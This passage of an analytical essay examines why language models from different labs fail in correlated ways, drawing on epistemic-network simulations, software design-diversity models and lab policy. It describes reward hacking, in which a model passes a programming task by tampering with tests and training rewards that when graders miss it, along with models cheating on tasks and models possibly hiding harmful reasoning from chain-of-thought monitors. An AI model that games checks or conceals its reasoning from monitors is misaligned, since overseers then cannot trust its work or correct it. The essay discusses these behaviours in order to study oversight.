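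*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a different baseline. For each pair of models, it uses the answers of all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. This accounts for some wrong answers being especially tempting, but the result also depends on which models are included, because the baseline treats a mistake they all share as expected.

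The right baseline depends on the purpose. A test of whether labs influence each other should allow for difficulty, since hard questions can make unrelated models fail together. Someone who wants a backup should count all joint failures, because a second model that fails on the same case is no help, whatever the reason. The adjustment by Jo and colleagues therefore weakens the case that models are alike because labs copy each other, but it doesn't make two models from different labs any safer to use together.

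Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Even when joint outcomes are what matter, random ranking can mislead as a baseline, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job and 20 careful human recruiters would also reject many of the same people. Only a comparison with such recruiters would show how many rejections were due to the models' shared mistakes.

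### Similar methods and different behaviour

Models that know similar things can still behave differently. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, the models favoured the same idea but answered in different ways. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors instead of giving one, and most of those lists came from five models. Even models from one company can differ, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 did in following precise instructions.

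The frontier labs all build large language models and train them with reinforcement learning. Whether that training encourages cheating depends on details this description leaves out, especially how easily the model can fool the grader. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, of which 15 fail without cheating and one passes by tampering with the tests. If the grader misses the tampering, the GRPO algorithm gives that attempt an advantage of about +3.9, which makes cheating much more likely. If the grader detects it, all 16 attempts fail and the model learns nothing from the task. Two labs could therefore use the same algorithm on the same tasks and produce very different models because one had a better grader.

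That would fit Sutskever's view that models diverge mostly in post-training. Researchers could test this with open-weight models that are available in versions from before and after post-training. They could give both versions the same questions and check whether models from different labs share fewer errors after post-training.

Whatever labs share can limit all their models in the same way. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a rare group of people missing from a shared dataset. If the group makes up a fraction *q* of the population and the dataset is a random sample of *n* people, the chance that it contains nobody from the group is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, that chance is about 37% with a sample of 1,000 and about one in 22,000 with a sample of 10,000. Every model trained on a sample that misses the group may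 be wrong about it, even if the model is accurate overall, and training more models on the same sample won't supply the missing evidence.

Different methods can also lead to the same failures. The two student programs that didn't handle the 180-degree case correctly used different algorithms but failed on the same inputs. Similarly, a lab could replace the transformer and still have the same gaps in its data. It could also fix a failure that its rivals still have without replacing the transformer.

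Very different rates of bad behaviour don't guarantee different failures either. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of tasks and another on 60%, including every task where the first one cheats. The correlation would be only about 0.08 because the first model cheats so rarely, but a customer who used the second as a backup for the first would gain no protection. To find out whether one model can cover for another, the customer would have to check what the second did on the tasks where the first cheated.

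## What would keep research teams separate, and what it would cost

If models from different labs share too many failures, one remedy is to keep the labs' research teams separate. That could help or hurt research, because contact between teams spreads both good ideas and misleading early results. A whole field can drop the better of two methods because every team saw the same early results against it.

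### Why less contact can help

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers. They have an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Their estimates of the probability that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

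Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below a half, so everyone works on the old treatment and learns nothing more about the new one. The chance of permanently losing the better treatment this way was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

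Zollman then simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs, in which researchers saw only their own results and those of the researchers they were linked to. Each researcher was linked to two neighbours in a ring (a "cycle") or to everyone else (a "complete" network). Over 10,000 runs for each group size, groups in a cycle settled on the better method more often than groups in a complete network, but took much longer.

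The pattern held when Zollman tried every possible network of three to six researchers. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The groups still needed those links, because a researcher who has given up on the new method can return to it only after hearing from someone who hasn't.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), for problems with a huge number of possible solutions. They simulated 100 problem-solvers, each with a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on some of the others. Problem-solvers copied a better solution if they could see one, and otherwise tried changing one of their own choices. Well-connected groups improved quickly, but soon everyone had the same solution, which no single change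 could improve. Poorly connected groups explored more and did better in the long run.

This is closer to what AI labs do than choosing between two treatments, because a model's architecture combines many parts that affect one another. If every lab starts from the best published combination and changes one part at a time, they may all miss a better combination that differs in five parts.

### When less contact only slows research

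*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with other settings and found that the benefit often disappeared. In the original simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, so the new method averaged 501 successes, but luck typically moved that number by about 16. The new method therefore scored below 500 in about 46% of these batches.

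If the new method works 52.5% of the time, it scores below 500 in only about 5% of batches. With ten researchers and this success rate, Rosenstock and colleagues found no difference in reliability between the cycle and the complete network. Even at a 51% success rate, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points.

Larger groups also had less to gain from keeping researchers apart. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and those in the cycle found it in 100%. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

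Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" in their 2016 preprint. They dropped that phrase from the published abstract, but still prefer other remedies in the published paper. Researchers can keep testing both methods, or demand more evidence before they drop one, without ignoring anyone's data. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, the cycle did better when researchers tried the method they thought worse 5% of the time, but the complete network did better at 35%.

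Experiments with people give some support to both sides. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews several in which limiting information helped groups solve hard search problems because members tried more varied solutions. Zollman also warns that groups with less contact take longer to agree, and that some ways of preserving variety can split them into hostile camps. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment with networks of 16 people. People in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories.

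Frontier labs meet some of the conditions under which separation helps. There are only a few such labs, and full-scale training runs are so expensive that each lab sees few results. But separation helps little when one method is clearly better. Labs could see that o1's gains in mathematics mattered without years of independent work. Separation is more likely to help when the differences between methods are hard to measure, as with rare dangerous behaviour or the weakness in long reasoning that MiniMax's first benchmarks missed.

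A mistake in AI also needn't be as permanent as in Zollman's model. Researchers did eventually return to neural networks, though it took decades.

### Different methods instead of separate teams

Separation alone doesn't stop two teams from finding the same things hard, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers showed. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the teams also have to use different methods. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model by giving each method its own difficulty for each input. If θ_A(*x*) is the probability that a team using method A fails on input *x*, and θ_B(*x*) is the same for method B, then

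P(both fail) = E[θ_Aθ_B] = *p*_A*p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two methods' overall failure rates. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When both teams use the same method, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, so it can't be negative.

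In the earlier example, each team failed on 55% of a hard tenth of the inputs and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Suppose method B has the same failure rates but a different set of hard inputs:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both teams fail |
|---|---|
| All | 3.25% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 1% |
| None | 0.75% |

With no hard inputs in common, the teams fail together less often than the 1% that independence would give. Engineers can't count on this. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between the two difficulties in two experiments. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in the other experiment, but *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calls the second case "rather a contrived one". A partial overlap would still be clearly better than using the same method twice.

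The second method also has to be reasonably good. If method B failed on 40% of inputs of every kind, the two teams would fail together on 4% of inputs, which is worse than having two teams use method A. LeCun's world models are very different from language models, but they can't serve as a backup for a programming model until they can program. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that when a system takes a majority vote, three different methods can do worse than three versions made with the same one.

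Littlewood and Miller proved that when one working system is enough and the available methods are equally good, the best plan is to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the methods. With five teams and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The frontier labs are spread much less evenly than that, since nearly all of them build transformers. Another transformer lab would probably add less protection than the first good lab to use something else.

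### Barriers between labs

Blocking one route may do little if ideas can spread by another. Suppose a discovery would take an average of 12 months to reach a rival through papers alone, 6 months through people who change jobs, and 4 months through study of the finished product. If the routes are independent and a leak is equally likely in any month, their monthly rates add up to 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the discovery reaches the rival in 2 months on average. Stopping people from moving raises this to 3 months, and stopping papers as well raises it to 4.

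**Waiting periods for people who move between labs** already apply to some of Google DeepMind's British staff, but California's courts generally won't enforce them. A year's wait would make a recruit's knowledge of current experiments stale, but it would have less effect on habits and opinions, which last longer, or on what candidates say in interviews. Labs also can't legally agree not to hire from each other. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to recruit one another's staff, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled a related lawsuit by employees for $415 million. A waiting period that covered every lab would need a change in the law, and researchers would lose a year's income whenever they changed labs unless employers paid them during the wait.

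Labs can also delay publication, as DeepMind has done with its six-month embargo on some papers. During the delay, rivals can't copy a method's details, but they can still learn from the product, as DeepSeek did from o1. Delays also hurt universities and small companies, which rely on papers more than the big labs do, and give outsiders less chance to find errors.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have some private tests. A test that only one lab knows about can't lead its rivals to the same ideas, but customers want scores they can compare, so every lab still trains with public benchmarks in mind. Suppliers that write practice tasks for several labs may also give them similar ideas about what to test. An outside evaluator could partly avoid this by writing a large set of problems and showing each lab its results on a different part. The labs would then fix different failures, and the evaluator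 could still compare their models on problems that none of them had seen. I don't know of an evaluator that does this.

**Funding other chips and methods** wouldn't stop ideas from spreading, but it would give some teams a reason to work on different ones. The British government's Sovereign AI fund has invested in Ineffable, which wants to train AI without human data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme called Scaling Compute to look for much cheaper kinds of AI hardware. Its £42 million budget is roughly 0.02% of what Anthropic has committed to spend with its three main cloud providers. The new teams would still hire people who had learnt AI research by working on transformers. If one team succeeded, the big labs would probably copy it, which would give the field a better method but not necessarily more variety.

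Labs already have some **separate data**. Google has YouTube, Meta has its social networks, and SpaceXAI has posts on X. But they all also use the public web, which contains answers from one another's models, and data owners often sell to more than one lab. Reddit made deals with both Google and OpenAI in 2024.

Dividing up existing data would be a poor way to make labs independent. In the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 people had a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one in 1,000. If two labs split that sample, each gets 500 people and misses the group about 61% of the time, but the chance that both miss it is still 37%. Each lab's model is worse, and the pair is no more likely to cover the group. If each lab instead collected its own 1,000 people, the chance that both missed it would fall to about 14%. Separate data therefore helps mainly when somebody pays to collect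 more of it.

### What contact is good for

Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner, although Airbus used it on the A320. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided this because separation would restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication was an important way to catch errors in the requirements, which tell every team what to build. If separate teams can't talk to the people who would notice such an error, they may all build the wrong thing.

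The machine-learning researcher François Fleuret argues that staff turnover keeps information flowing between companies and prevents any single provider from becoming dominant. In the earlier example of a lab that keeps doubling its efficiency, rivals that had to wait two years for its discoveries were behind by a factor of 16. Customers would have little reason to buy from labs that far behind. Some might close, and a policy meant to produce several independent attempts could leave only one.

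Turnover spreads knowledge to weaker labs if some researchers leave the leader for them, but it strengthens the leader if everyone wants to work there. There are signs of both. DeepMind has lost staff to several rivals, while Anthropic hires far more people than it loses.

Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, argues that similarity between labs itself makes the world safer. If four labs use four different methods, any of the four could be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas if they all use the same method, only that one could. Sharing a method also means that safety researchers have only one kind of system to study.

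Suppose each method has a 10% chance of being catastrophically dangerous, and one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 10% with one method and 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, with four independent methods. Now suppose safety researchers could cut a method's risk to 4% if they all worked on it, but only to 8% if they divided their time among four. The risk would then be 4% with one method and 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, with four.

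The earlier arithmetic about backups favored independent methods because one working system was enough to prevent a failure, but in Nardo's case one failing system is enough to cause a failure. Which case applies depends largely on whether the other labs could stop a dangerous system. If the labs use four independent methods, at least one is almost certain to be safe, whereas if they all use the same dangerous method, none has a safe system to stop it with.

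Let *s* be the probability that the labs with safe systems stop the dangerous ones in time. Without extra safety research, the risk with four methods is about 34% × (1 − *s*), which is below 10% only if *s* is more than about 71%. For much smaller risks, the threshold approaches 75%, or 1 − 1/*n* with *n* labs. So Nardo's argument is strong for dangers that would spread too fast for anyone to stop, but weak for dangers like a hidden bug in a program, which a different model could catch before anyone ran the program.

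It also matters whether anyone tests the methods before release and can block the dangerous ones. With perfect tests, the chance of having no safe option would be one in ten with a single method and one in 10,000 with four. Today's tests are far from perfect, and no one has the authority to block releases at every lab.

The calculation treats labs as either identical or independent, but they are neither. Labs that train transformers with reinforcement learning may still use very different graders, so a safety result for one lab's model may not hold for another's. Nardo's point about research is more convincing for features that all the models share.

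### Safety research across labs

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is an example of research on such a feature. Its roughly 40 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, recommended that labs have software read a model's chain of thought and flag any sign that the model intends to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues based this partly on how a transformer works. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers, and it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where people can usually follow it. This applies to every lab that uses an ordinary transformer. They warned that it might not apply to new architectures that let a model reason at length internally, and that a model might hide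 harmful reasoning behind text that looks harmless.

Contact between labs also lets them test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published what they found. The exchange was useful partly because the labs, working separately, had developed different tests.

GPT-6 Astra has since tested Nardo's argument in practice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Press reports suggested that it uses a "looped transformer", which can do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, one lab has changed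 a shared design and made a shared safety method less useful, as Nardo would fear.

But Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, and Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models". So a new architecture may not be the only cause. Because the labs are similar, safety researchers could propose one method for all of them, but that method may also stop working at all of them around the same time.

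Keeping the method useful could require large sacrifices from a lab, such as giving up a more efficient design. Davies and Bearman point out that most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make such sacrifices without assurance that its competitors will do the same. Labs that had no contact couldn't give one another that assurance.

Davies and Bearman propose that labs regularly report five things, including how readable a model's reasoning is and how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, though each of the five has been reported by at least one company. Public reporting may not be enough, since OpenAI reported Astra's problem and released the model anyway.

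Korbak and colleagues had asked labs to converge on standard tests of monitorability, which would make their results easier to compare. Davies and Bearman let each lab choose its own test, so that it can use the best one available and has less opportunity to game the result. That would also preserve some useful independence, because if one lab's test misses a way for models to hide their reasoning, another lab's may still catch it.
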